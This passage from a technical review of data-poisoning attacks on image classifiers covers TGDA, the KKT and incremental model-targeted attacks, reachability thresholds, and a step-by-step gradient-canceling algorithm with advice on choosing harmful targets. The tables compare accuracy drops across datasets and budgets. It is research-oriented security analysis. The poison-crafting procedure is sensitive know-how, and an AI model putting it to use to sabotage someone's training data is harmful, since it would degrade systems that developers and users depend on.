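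A more recent attack, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), keeps the bilevel objective but calculates the victim's response more accurately. The paper credits Lu and colleagues with the first non-trivial availability attacks on deep models. Its own method differentiates through an entire training run, storing only selected stages to save memory. Each step of the attack trains a new network from random weights on shuffled data, so the poison has to work from many starting points.

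The attacker in that experiment replaced 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network achieves on clean data. The researchers had modified the victim's training to make the loss respond more smoothly to changes in the data, which a real attacker could not do. When they used the same poison against a standard version of the network, accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

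This is about four times the share of poison, the kind of result that Lu and colleagues had hoped for. However, the attacker had more freedom than in TGDA because the attack also optimized the labels. The poison replaced clean images instead of adding to them, but losing 2.5% of the clean data should matter little. Pixel values had to stay within the valid range, while TGDA sets no explicit limit on how far its images may change. Because of these differences, the experiment can't show how much a better gradient would improve a clean-label attack. It does show that a deep network is much less resistant to a few percent of poison than the TGDA results suggest.

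### How far to trust the comparison

The average TGDA drops come from three runs, with standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.09 points. Lu and colleagues report no spread for the MNIST baselines. They ran the min-max and back-gradient attacks with those attacks' original code, outside the framework they built for TGDA, and took MetaPoison's settings, which suited other problems, from its original paper. The table therefore shows how the older attacks perform with little adaptation, and careful tuning might narrow the gap.

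The largest drop, on ResNet-18, is the hardest to check because the public code, *TGDA Attack*, lists only the three MNIST models and the small CIFAR-10 network. All the images are also tiny, and even those in TinyImageNet are very different from the photographs developers use to train commercial systems.

In 2023, Lu and colleagues compared the weights of networks poisoned by TGDA with those of clean networks. On MNIST, the relative change was 0.55 for the fully connected network and 0.74 for the convolutional one, more than half the weights' original size. Some of that movement may be harmless drift, since two training runs on slightly different data rarely end at the same weights. The researchers then used parameter corruption, which changes the clean weights directly, and limited the relative change to 0.5. The fully connected network lost 20.03 points and the convolutional network 24.78.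 TGDA had moved the weights further but done less than a tenth of the damage. This left open whether the attack was poorly optimized or whether no poison could have moved the weights to such harmful values.

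## How much poison is needed to reach a chosen bad model

Most of the attacks described so far look for poison that harms whatever model the victim ends up with. In a model-targeted attack, the attacker first picks a set of bad weights, called the target parameters, and then looks for poison that makes training end at them. Because the target is fixed, the attacker no longer has to predict how the trained weights respond to each change in the poison, which was the hardest part of the bilevel problem. It remains uncertain whether any poison can produce those weights and, if so, how much is needed.

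### Model-targeted attacks on simple models

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built such an attack for linear classifiers with two classes. They call the target "decoy parameters". If the loss ℓ is strictly convex, training ends at the decoy *w* exactly when the total gradient there is zero:

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{clean}} \nabla_w \ell(z; w) \;+\; \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{poison}} \nabla_w \ell(z; w) \;=\; 0$$

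The first sum does not depend on the poison, so the attacker computes it once. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned points to minimize the squared length of the whole expression, which requires neither retraining nor an inverse Hessian. The equation is one of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for an optimum, so Koh and colleagues named the method the KKT attack.

A good decoy has a high error on test data but a low loss on the clean training data, because a little poison cannot keep the victim model at weights that training on the clean data would strongly push it away from. Koh and colleagues find candidate decoys by training on the clean data plus repeated copies of hard test points with flipped labels. For a spam dataset, they kept 48 candidates, built poison for each and used the most harmful. They also proved that copies of just two distinct points, one per class, can do as much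 damage to these classifiers as any more varied poison. The proof does not limit the number of copies, so it does not show how much poison is needed.

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that adds poison one point at a time. At each step, the attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison so far, then adds the point whose loss under this model most exceeds its loss under the target model. For convex losses with suitable regularization (a penalty on large weights), the trained model provably approaches the target as the number of poison points grows.

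They also prove a lower bound on the number of points that any attacker needs. Without regularization it reads

$$|D_p| \;\ge\; \frac{L(w_{target}) - L(w)}{\max_{z}\,\big[\ell(z; w) - \ell(z; w_{target})\big]}$$

where *L* is the total loss on the clean data and *w* is any other set of weights. The numerator is the amount by which the clean data prefer *w* to the target. The denominator is the most that a single poisoned point can do to reverse that preference. With fewer points than this ratio, *w* still has a lower total loss than the target, so training does not choose the target.

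The table shows the bound for a support vector machine that separates the digits 1 and 7. It was trained on 13,007 clean images and was 98.9% accurate before the attack. Each lower bound is on the amount of poison needed to reach a classifier that the attack produced.

| Accuracy after the attack | Poisoned points used | Budget used | Lower bound | Lower bound as a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.6% | 1,737 | 13% | 874 | 7% |
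| 90.2% | 5,458 | 42% | 3,850 | 30% |
| 85.9% | 6,192 | 48% | 4,904 | 38% |

Even the least damaged of these classifiers, with accuracy about four points below the clean accuracy, takes a poisoning budget of at least 7% to reach. This bound applies to one target at a time, so other classifiers with the same accuracy may need less.

This method is poorly suited to neural networks because it retrains the model after every added point and its guarantees require a convex loss. Even for logistic regression, Suya and colleagues could not compute their bound, because they had no reliable way to find the maximum in its denominator.

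### Stronger targets from parameter corruption

Training on flipped labels barely harms a neural network, so an attacker needs a better source of target weights. Research on how well networks tolerate damage to their weights, for example from deteriorating hardware, provided one. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) add a small vector *a* to the trained weights and ask which *a* of a given size raises the loss the most. For small changes, the loss rises by about the inner product ⟨a, g⟩ of *a* and the loss gradient *g*, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A formula therefore gives the best *a* without a search. If the limit is on the length of *a*, then *a* points along *g*. If the limit is on each weight separately, every weight moves by the maximum amount in the direction of its gradient's sign.

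The gradient matters because a network has millions of weights, so a random direction is almost at right angles to *g* and moving along it hardly changes the loss. When Sun and colleagues shifted every weight of a CIFAR-10 network by 0.001 in the direction of its gradient's sign, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 36.1%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

Lu and colleagues call this method GradPC and limit the change to a fraction ε_w of the original weights' size. It is the parameter corruption that did far more damage than TGDA to two MNIST networks at ε_w = 0.5. At ε_w = 1, the gap is wider still:

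| Victim | Relative weight change by TGDA | Drop from TGDA | Drop from GradPC at ε_w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.45 | 2.79 | 70.87 |
| Fully connected network | 0.55 | 1.50 | 66.90 |
| Convolutional network | 0.74 | 1.11 | 86.15 |

GradPC reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 12.98%, little better than guessing. On logistic regression, TGDA moved the weights more than twice as far as GradPC but did only a small fraction as much damage.

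Random changes sometimes produce better targets than GradPC. At ε_w = 0.1, they lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 27.13 points, while GradPC lowered it by only 0.44. Sun and colleagues found the reverse on larger networks. At ε_w = 1, GradPC lowered accuracy more than random changes did on all three models, but the difference was always less than seven points.

### Reachable weights

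To find out whether TGDA is poorly optimized or no poison could do as much damage as GradPC, Lu and colleagues ask whether suitable poison exists, leaving aside how to find it. Let g(μ) be the average gradient of the loss on the clean data, measured at the target weights *w*, and let g(ν) be the average gradient on the poison. The target is poisoning reachable if some permitted poison makes the average gradient on the mixed data zero:

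$$(1-\lambda)\,g(\mu) + \lambda\,g(\nu) = 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g(\mu) + \varepsilon\, g(\nu) = 0$$

The poison's average gradient must therefore point in the opposite direction to the clean data's and be 1/ε times as long, or 33 times as long with a 3% budget. Checking this condition requires no training, since both gradients are measured at weights the attacker has already chosen.

More poison never makes a target model harder to reach. If a certain amount is enough, the attacker can make any additional poison by copying the mix of clean and poisoned data, whose average gradient at the target is already zero.

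Whether a small budget is enough depends on the loss. In least-squares regression, the model predicts a number w·x for an input x with label y, and its loss is half the squared error. The gradient for one example is (w·x − y)x, which the attacker can make arbitrarily large. If every poisoned example has the input x = g(μ) and the label y = w·x + 1/ε, its gradient is −g(μ)/ε, which satisfies the condition. An attacker who may use extreme labels can therefore reach any target with any budget above zero. At a budget of 3%, each poisoned label exceeds the model's prediction by about 33.

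Statisticians have long known that a single bad point can move a least-squares fit arbitrarily far. The reachability result adds that the attacker can choose where the fit ends up. When Lu and colleagues tried this on artificial data, the poison produced the target model at every budget, but the poison points lay further from the clean data when the budget was smaller.

### A threshold for logistic regression

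Logistic regression is different because a poisoned point can pull the weights only so hard in one particular direction. With labels y = +1 or −1, its loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), where t = y(w·x) is the margin. The margin is positive if the model classifies the example correctly and grows with the model's confidence. The gradient for one example is

$$g(x,y) = -\frac{y\,x}{1+e^{t}}$$

This gradient can still be very long, because *x* can be. The limit appears in its inner product with the target weights themselves:

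$$\langle w, g(x,y)\rangle = -\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}$$

If the target misclassifies the example, *t* is negative and this quantity is positive, with no upper limit. If the target classifies the example correctly, the quantity is negative. A larger input then increases *t*, but the target's growing confidence shrinks the factor 1/(1 + e^t), eventually faster than *t* grows. The ratio t/(1 + e^t) is 0.269 at t = 1 and only 0.072 at t = 4. Setting its derivative to zero gives (t − 1)e^(t−1) = 1/e, so the ratio peaks at t ≈ 1.278, where it equals t − 1, or about 0.278. This maximum is 𝒲(1/e), where Lambert's function 𝒲(a) is the solution *s* of s·e^s = a.

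The threshold follows by taking the inner product of the reachability condition with *w*. No poisoned point can contribute less than −𝒲(1/e), and neither can an average of poisoned points, so

$$\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle = -\varepsilon\,\langle w, g(\nu)\rangle \le \varepsilon\,\mathcal{W}(1/e)$$

and the budget must satisfy

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle}{\mathcal{W}(1/e)},\; 0\right\}, \qquad \mathcal{W}(1/e)\approx 0.278$$

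If the poison budget ε is below τ, no poison can make the target stationary. If poisoned inputs can take any value and τ is positive, a budget of τ is also enough. Lu and colleagues put all the poison at one location, x = α·g(μ), with the label +1. The poison's gradient then lies along the same line as the clean gradient, and some α makes the two cancel whenever ε is at least τ.

The inner product ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is the rate at which the clean loss rises as all the weights grow by the same factor. This rate is high for a bad model, because the model makes confident mistakes on clean data and larger weights would make it more confident in them. The clean data therefore pull the weights toward zero, and each poisoned point can counter that pull by at most 0.278.

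The formula for the bound from Suya and colleagues allows any alternative weights *w*, including a slightly shrunken copy of the target. As the copy approaches the target, the bound approaches Nτ poisoned points, where N is the number of clean points. Using a shrunken copy avoids the difficult maximization, because each possible poisoned point's effect then depends only on its margin.

Other losses give the same kind of threshold with a different constant. The largest pull per point is 1 for the hinge loss of support vector machines and 1/e, or about 0.368, for the exponential loss used in AdaBoost. Lu and colleagues also constructed a loss that is zero for every correctly classified example, for which the largest pull is zero. With this loss, poisoning cannot reach a target that misclassifies even one clean point as long as any clean data remain. They note that the loss may not be sensible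 in practice.

### Three training points

Lu and colleagues illustrate the threshold with three clean points on a line. The inputs 1 and −1 have the label +, and the input 0 has the label −. Each point also has a second feature that is always 1, so that the second weight acts as a constant offset. Suppose the weights are (0, b). The model then assigns the same probability of +, e^b/(1 + e^b), to every input, and the average clean gradient is

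$$g(\mu) = \frac13\left(0,\; \frac{e^b-2}{1+e^b}\right)$$

This is zero at b = ln 2, the clean optimum. There the model predicts + with probability 2/3, which matches the data because two of the three labels are +.

Now take the target (0, 2 ln 2), for which e^b = 4 and the probability of + is 0.8. The second entry of the average gradient is (1/3)(2/5) ≈ 0.133. Multiplying by the weight 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386 gives ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ ≈ 0.185, so

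$$\tau \approx \frac{0.185}{0.278} \approx 0.664$$

For three clean points, the threshold is 1.99 poisoned points. Adding two points at input 0 with the label + gives a budget of 2/3, just above the threshold. At the target weights, each added point has the gradient −(0, 1)/(1 + 4) = (0, −0.2), so together they add −0.4 to the second entry. The three clean points add 3 × 0.133 = 0.4. The total is exactly zero, and because the loss is convex, training on the five points ends at the target. Four of the five labels are now +, which matches the model's probability of 0.8.

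These two points are almost as efficient as poison can be, with a margin of 1.386 instead of the ideal 1.278. To reach the ideal margin, the attacker would have to change the second feature from 1 to 0.92, which is usually impossible because the learning program adds that feature itself. The exact minimum in this example is therefore 2/3 instead of 0.664. The next table repeats the calculation for other targets along the same line.

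| Target weights | Probability of + | Threshold τ | Smallest budget if the second feature stays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5 ln 2) | 0.59 | 0 | 0.14 |
| (0, ln 2) | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1.5 ln 2) | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| (0, 2 ln 2) | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| (0, 3 ln 2) | 0.89 | 1.66 | 2.00 |

The threshold in the first row is zero, so any positive budget is enough if inputs are unrestricted. With a 1% budget, the attacker would need a poisoned point whose second feature is about −8.5. If that feature is fixed at 1, the attacker needs a 14% budget.

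### Why a smaller target needs less poison

All five models in the table predict + for every input, so they have the same accuracy, yet their thresholds range from 0 to 1.66. The predicted class depends only on the sign of w·x, which does not change if all the weights shrink by the same factor. But the training loss also depends on the model's confidence, so clean data push training away from a confidently wrong model much more strongly than from one that is wrong with low confidence.

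For logistic regression, halving the target model's weights cuts a positive threshold τ by at least half. The threshold depends on the inner product of the weights and the clean gradient. Halving the weights cannot increase the gradient's component along them, because the loss is convex, so the inner product falls by at least half if it is positive. Lu and colleagues found that τ fell from 1.15 to 0.54 for one of their MNIST targets.

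Since τ approaches zero as the weights shrink, an attacker who can use arbitrarily large inputs could give logistic regression any decision boundary with any budget, even one that misclassifies everything. The inputs must again grow as the weights shrink, because the most efficient poison has a margin of about 1.278 under the target weights. If the weights are ten times smaller, the inputs must be ten times larger. Pixel values have a fixed range, so shrinking the target eventually stops helping.

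The same constant appeared years earlier in research on machine teaching, in which a benign teacher designs the smallest training set that produces a chosen model. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) assumes no clean data, so the training examples only have to cancel the gradient of a regularization penalty, (r/2)‖w‖². That gradient is r·w, and its inner product with *w* is r‖w‖². Repeating the argument with this term in place of the clean data shows that logistic regression needs r‖w‖²/0.278 training examples, rounded up. If r‖w‖² is 10, that is 36 examples, and halving the weights reduces the number to 9. For ridge regression, which is least squares with the same penalty, one example is always enough.

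Liu and Zhu also found that a single example is enough for logistic regression if the teacher needs to match only the decision boundary. The teacher can then choose a target with the same boundary but much smaller weights, as the poisoner does.

### More classes and neural networks

For a classifier with *c* classes and a single example, the inner product of weights and gradient is the average of the class scores, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the score of the labeled class. It is lowest when all the other classes tie at a certain distance behind the labeled one. The lowest value is −𝒲((c−1)/e), which gives the threshold

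$$\tau(c) = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle}{\mathcal{W}\big((c-1)/e\big)},\; 0\right\}$$

For two classes, this is the earlier formula. The denominator grows to about 1.10 for ten classes and 3.15 for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet.

With more than two classes, a budget of τ(c) is necessary but may not be enough. Reaching the target requires every entry of a *c*-by-*c* matrix to be zero, but the threshold accounts only for the sum of the diagonal entries, which can be zero even when the entries are not.

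The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier whose inputs are features computed by the earlier layers, so the same bound applies to that layer. But the gradient for the earlier layers must vanish too, and the attacker can only use features that some image produces. These requirements can raise the necessary budget above τ(c) but never lower it. Two distinct poisoned points may also no longer be enough, because the last layer alone can require as many as nine in a ten-class network.

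In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues report τ(2) even for datasets with many classes, because they found it "much more indicative" than τ(c). τ(2) is about 4 times the proved bound for ten classes and about 11 times for TinyImageNet. The last column below shows their values divided by the ratio of the two denominators.

| Victim | Accuracy drop at the target | Reported τ(2) | Proved bound τ(c) |
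|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 1.15 | 0.29 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 20.03 | 2.48 | 0.63 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 24.78 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 0.33 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 1.08 | 0.10 |

Even the proved bounds are at least three times a 3% budget, so a few percent of poison cannot hold any of these models exactly at its target. For budgets between the two columns, the theory does not determine whether the target can be reached. For example, τ(2) predicts that an attack with a 100% budget will fail to reach the fully connected network's target, but no theorem proves that it must fail.

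Changing the prediction for a single image takes far less poison. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) move the weights of a clean CIFAR-10 network one gradient step, just far enough that the network misclassifies a chosen test image as a chosen class. They then compute the multiclass threshold for the resulting network. The average thresholds they list range from 0.04% to 0.34%.

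Xu and colleagues used these thresholds to predict which wrong class is easiest to induce. For each of the ten true classes, they compared the wrong classes that a targeted attack induced most and least often. The easier class had the lower threshold for every true class except dogs and horses, but the differences were small compared with the spread between images. The attack used 1% poison, well above all of these average thresholds, and still failed in 43% of trials for the hardest wrong class for airplanes. This can happen because meeting the threshold is necessary but not sufficient.

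### What the threshold leaves open

In logistic regression, training ends where the gradient is zero because the loss is convex, but a deep network's loss has many stationary points that training never finds. For example, a plain network with hidden layers and every weight set to zero gives all ten classes the same score on every image, so its accuracy is 10%. CIFAR-10 has equally many training images of each class, so the average clean gradient at these weights is exactly zero. By the definition, this model is reachable without any poison, but training from random weights does not end there, since the loss falls in some directions away from it. Lu and colleagues mention that the definition could include requirements on curvature or stability, but their threshold includes none.

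The threshold also applies only to reaching the target exactly, and an attacker can do harm with less poison. In the three-point example, adding one point instead of two makes the share of + labels 3/4, and training ends at (0, ln 3). Half of the required poison moves the model 58% of the way from the clean optimum to the target. In the experiments on real images, too, amounts of poison well below τ caused a large part of the target's accuracy drop.

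With too little poison, trying to match the target model exactly can do less damage than just trying to get closer to it with each point. Suya and colleagues compared their own attack, which takes the incremental approach, with the KKT attack, which aims for an exact match. Both used 3,907 poisoned points and the same target, a logistic regression model for the digits 1 and 7 with 84.5% accuracy. The incremental attack lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 87.1%, while the KKT attack lowered it only to 97.1%. They attribute such failures partly to trying to match the target exactly with too few points, and partly to an objective that is hard to optimize for logistic regression.

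A high threshold for one bad model is little evidence that other bad models are hard to reach. The poison in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* lowered accuracy without aiming for a particular model. To rule out a large accuracy drop at a given budget, a defender would have to show that every set of weights with that drop is out of reach, which may be computationally infeasible.

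## The gradient-canceling attack and its accuracy drops

In the same 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues describe gradient canceling (GC), an attack for making poison that meets the reachability condition. The attacker chooses a set of bad weights and alters the poisoned images until their training gradient at those weights cancels that of the clean data. With a 3% budget, GC lowered the accuracy of five models by 6 to 23 percentage points, 2.5 to 8.6 times as much as TGDA did.

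These figures need a large downward correction because the MNIST results, and very probably the others, come from poisoned images whose pixels may lie outside the range of any real image. When Lu and colleagues forced the pixels back into the range of the clean data, the MNIST accuracy drops at 3% poisoning shrank by between 39% and 51%.

### The algorithm

GC minimizes the squared length of the combined gradient at the target weights *w*:

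$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\big\|\,g(\mu)+\varepsilon\, g(\nu)\,\big\|^2$$

As before, g(μ) is the average gradient on the clean data and g(ν) the average gradient on the poison. The objective is zero exactly when *w* is stationary on the mixed data.

1. The attacker chooses *w* and keeps it fixed from then on.
2. The attacker computes g(μ) once, in a single pass over the clean data, and stores it.
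3. The attacker copies εN random clean images with their labels. These copies are the starting poison.
4. The attacker computes the poison's average gradient and the residual r = g(μ) + ε g(ν), which is the part of the gradient still to be canceled.
5. The attacker moves the pixels of every poisoned image $x_j$ a small step against
$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j} = \frac1N\,\nabla_{x}\Big(\nabla_w L(x_j, y_j;\, w)^{\top} r\Big), \qquad r \text{ held fixed}$$
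6. If pixels have a permitted range, the attacker clips them to it, then returns to step 4.

Lu and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 epochs. The method could also optimize the labels, but they changed only the pixels.

The one-weight model used earlier to explain TGDA also illustrates GC. The clean data pull *w* toward 0, and the poison pulls it toward *x* with a 3% budget. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at *w* = 0.5. The clean gradient there is 0.5, and the poison gradient is 0.5 − *x*, weighted by 0.03. Poison that starts as a copy of the clean data (*x* = 0) leaves a residual of 0.515, slightly more than the 0.5 without poison. GC therefore raises *x* until the residual reaches zero at *x* ≈ 17.2. Training on this poison ends at 0.03 × 17.2/1.03, which is 0.5. If *x* cannot exceed 1, the smallest possible residual is 0.485, and training ends at 0.029.

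### Why the loop needs no retraining

TGDA must estimate how the victim's trained weights respond to each change in the poison, which requires a simulated victim and an inverse Hessian. GC keeps the weights fixed at *w*, so the objective depends directly on the poison, through the poison's gradient at *w*. The attacker trains a network only to obtain the clean model from which the target is made and, at the end, to test the poison.

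An update takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation because, as with TGDA, the software avoids writing out the second derivatives. For MNIST at a 3% budget, running 1,000 epochs over 1,260 poisoned images takes 1.26 million image evaluations, compared with 4.2 million to train a network on the 42,000 clean images for 100 epochs. The work grows with the budget because GC optimizes the pixels of every poisoned image separately. At a 100% budget, GC needs 42 million evaluations, whereas training TGDA's generator takes about the same amount of computation at any budget.

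The objective is convex in the distribution of the poison, though not in the pixels. Lu and colleagues describe a version based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm that exploits this convexity. Each round adds the point whose gradient most strongly opposes the residual and reduces the weight of the older points. That point is hard to find when the model is a neural network, and the algorithm produces a weighted mixture that the attacker would still have to sample from. They preferred to give all poisoned images equal weight and adjust their pixels.

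### Choosing the target

A useful target must be harmful and reachable within the attacker's poisoning budget. Lu and colleagues recommend generating several candidates with GradPC, the method that overwrites a model's weights directly, using a different size limit ε_w for each. The attacker discards candidates whose threshold τ exceeds the budget and runs GC on the rest. The attacker then keeps only the targets for which GC, at a budget near τ, cuts the objective to less than a tenth of its starting value, and picks the one with the largest accuracy drop on validation images.

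The main experiments do not follow the rule about budgets. They use the same target for each model at every budget, with ε_w = 1 for logistic regression and 0.5 for the other two MNIST models. The reported thresholds of all five targets are close to 1 or higher, so budgets of 3% and 10% are far below them.

### The difference from gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues devised gradient matching for targeted attacks, and Fowl and colleagues adapted it to cases where the attacker alters the whole training set. Like GC, gradient matching adjusts the poison's gradient without retraining a victim network. The poison's gradient has to match the gradient of a reversed loss. If the network gives the correct label a probability *p*, the ordinary loss is −log p and the reversed loss is −log(1 − p).

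In gradient matching, the attacker measures gradients at the clean weights, so the poison pushes training away from a good model without setting where it should end. In gradient canceling, the attacker measures them at the bad weights, so that training stays there once it reaches them.

Gradient matching also usually aligns only the directions of the gradients, not their lengths, because the reversed loss can have a gradient on a quite different scale from that of the ordinary loss. GC's objective includes the length as well, which determines whether a small amount of poison can outweigh the clean data.

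Lu and colleagues also ran gradient matching on the artificial least-squares problem where GC had reached its target at every budget, but gradient matching produced a different model each time.

Gradient matching is nevertheless a strong attack on single images. Xu and colleagues used it to poison 1% of CIFAR-10 so that a ResNet-18 would misclassify one chosen airplane as one chosen class. The attack's success rate averaged 79% across 100 airplanes and all nine wrong classes.

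### Accuracy drops after retraining

The table shows the accuracy drops that Lu and colleagues measured, in percentage points and grouped by budget. It covers every combination except TGDA at 10% on the fully connected network. "GM" stands for gradient matching.

| Victim | GC 3% | TGDA 3% | GM 3% | GC 10% | TGDA 10% | GM 10% | GC 100% | TGDA 100% | GM 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
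| MNIST, logistic regression | 22.97 | 2.79 | 3.33 | 63.83 | 4.01 | 8.14 | 67.01 | 8.97 | 12.13 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 6.10 | 1.50 | 2.82 | 9.77 | – | 3.71 | 12.05 | 5.49 | 4.03 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9.55 | 1.11 | 2.01 | 20.10 | 1.31 | 3.80 | 23.80 | 4.76 | 6.94 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13.73 | 5.54 | 6.01 | 16.40 | 6.28 | 7.62 | 18.33 | 17.21 | 9.80 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 13.22 | 4.42 | 5.53 | 16.11 | 6.52 | 7.72 | 20.15 | 14.33 | 10.85 |

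GC did the most damage in every comparison. With a 3% poisoning budget, it lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 7.7 percentage points per point of budget, the kind of ratio that TGDA's designers had hoped for. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.95% to 81.22%, so its error rate nearly quadrupled.

GC's advantage is largest at small budgets. Raising the budget from 3% to 100% added less than five points to GC's accuracy drop on ResNet-18, while TGDA's drop tripled and nearly matched GC's. At 3%, TGDA did less damage than gradient matching to all five victims, but at 100% it did more damage to three of them. GC's drop levels off because the attacker aims at one fixed model, and a successful attack brings the victim's accuracy down to that model's. The next table compares GC's drops with those of the GradPC targets.

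| Victim | Drop at the target | Reported τ | Share of that drop at 3% | At 100% | At a budget of τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 1.15 | 32% | 95% | 98% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 20.03 | 2.48 | 30% | 60% | 95% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 24.78 | 0.98 | 39% | 96% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 63% | 85% | 92% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 1.08 | 53% | 81% | 92% |

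With a budget of τ, GC did at least 92% as much damage as GradPC does by overwriting the weights. Much of the gap between TGDA and parameter corruption therefore came from poor optimization, at least for an attacker with a large budget and no limit on pixel values.

### Keeping the pixels within range

An ordinary image file cannot store a pixel darker than black or brighter than white. The published algorithm has a step that enforces such limits, but the main MNIST results are those of the attack without it. Lu and colleagues give both versions in their tests of defenses, where "clipped" means that they forced the finished poison into the range of the clean training set:

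| Victim | 3%, unclipped | 3%, clipped | 10%, unclipped | 10%, clipped | 100%, unclipped | 100%, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.97 | 11.28 | 63.83 | 26.77 | 67.01 | 28.99 |
| Fully connected | 6.10 | 3.25 | 9.77 | 5.10 | 12.05 | 6.53 |
| Convolutional | 9.55 | 5.87 | 20.10 | 12.50 | 23.80 | 13.32 |

(The clipping table in the paper has 22.79 for the first entry, evidently with two digits swapped, since three other tables have 22.97.)

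The clipped figures apply to an attacker who posts images online for others to collect. A victim who accepts data as raw arrays of numbers could receive out-of-range values, but a one-line check would detect them.

Clipping poisoned images to valid pixel values weakens the attack most for logistic regression. Even when half of the final training set was poison, the clipped attack achieved only 41% of the target's accuracy drop, compared with 95% for the unclipped attack. Clipping limits the gradient each poisoned image can contribute, and adding more images did little to compensate.

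Clipped GC still did more damage than the other two attacks, but on the fully connected network its lead over gradient matching at 3% was only 0.43 points. The comparison may be slightly unfair to GC, since TGDA has no explicit pixel limit either. GC might also do better if the attacker clipped after every update, so that later updates could compensate for what clipping removes.

Lu and colleagues tested clipping only on MNIST. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* reports a rerun of GC on CIFAR-10 with pixels restricted to the valid range. Changing 2.5% of the training images lowered accuracy by less than one point. The paper attributes the difference from the published 13.73-point drop to the pixel restriction, which implies that the published CIFAR-10 poison was unclipped. The TinyImageNet poison was presumably unclipped too, since it comes from the same set of experiments.

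The pixel limit may not explain the whole difference. Clipping removed about half of the damage on MNIST, while more than nine tenths disappeared in the rerun. The rerun also used a smaller network, ResNet-9, and a short training schedule of 12 epochs. GC depends heavily on the choice of target, and researchers who run it as a baseline for their own attack have less reason to search for a good target.

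### Two reruns that disagree

A second rerun supports the opposite conclusion. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, used GC to damage a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then tested whether a developer could remove the effect without retraining from scratch. Two of them, Lu and Kamath, had also developed GC.

| Experiment | Network | Poison as a share of training data | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison |
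|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 2.9% | 94.95% | 81.22% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 1.5% | 89.24% | 81.67% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 2% | 89.24% | 77.20% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 2.5% | 89.24% | 69.62% |
| *Metagradient Descent* | ResNet-9 | 2.5% | 92.4% | above 91.4% |

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured an accuracy drop of nearly 20 points with 1,250 poisoned images, more than in the original experiment, which poisoned a slightly larger share of the training data. The true drop may be larger, because their clean accuracy of 89.24% comes from a comparison that allowed ten epochs of training, while the poisoned networks trained for 100.

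At the same share of poison, the two reruns differ by almost 19 points. The size of the larger drop suggests that the pixels in that rerun were free to leave the valid range, though a better target could also account for part of it. Once the developer knew which images were poisoned, ten more epochs on the clean images alone were enough to bring accuracy back to about 87%. This fits how GC works, because without the poison nothing cancels the clean gradient that pulls the network away from its bad weights.

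The disagreement also affects how far later work has surpassed GC. The metagradient attack, which differentiates through whole training runs, lowered accuracy by about 14 points with 2.5% poison. The metagradient paper describes this as an order of magnitude better than GC, which is true of the paper's own rerun of GC. The attack is roughly level with the published GC result of 13.73 points at 3% poison, but it achieves its drop with valid pixels. Among attacks that produce real images, it is clearly the stronger on CIFAR-10, though it has the advantage of being allowed to choose labels as well.

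Other researchers have built on GC without poisoning a whole network. For example, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) adapts GC's code to attack models trained on top of an existing encoder.

### Aiming at a less confident model

A less confident version of the same target has a lower threshold τ. Lu and colleagues tested whether this helps in practice by halving the target weights on MNIST:

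| Victim | τ, original | τ, halved | 3%, original | 3%, halved | 10%, original | 10%, halved | 100%, original | 100%, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.15 | 0.54 | 22.97 | 44.11 | 63.83 | 67.22 | 67.01 | 79.55 |
| Fully connected | 2.48 | 1.41 | 6.10 | 9.29 | 9.77 | 11.01 | 12.05 | 15.33 |
| Convolutional | 0.98 | 0.42 | 9.55 | 12.03 | 20.10 | 21.55 | 23.80 | 24.56 |

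The halved target caused a larger accuracy drop in all nine cases. On logistic regression with 3% poison, it nearly doubled the drop. At 100%, the drop of 79.55 points exceeds the target's own 70.87, so training must have ended at a somewhat different and worse model than the one the attacker aimed at.

These results were obtained without clipping, and the gain may not carry over to valid images, because halving the weights reduces the amount of poison needed partly by requiring more extreme pixel values.

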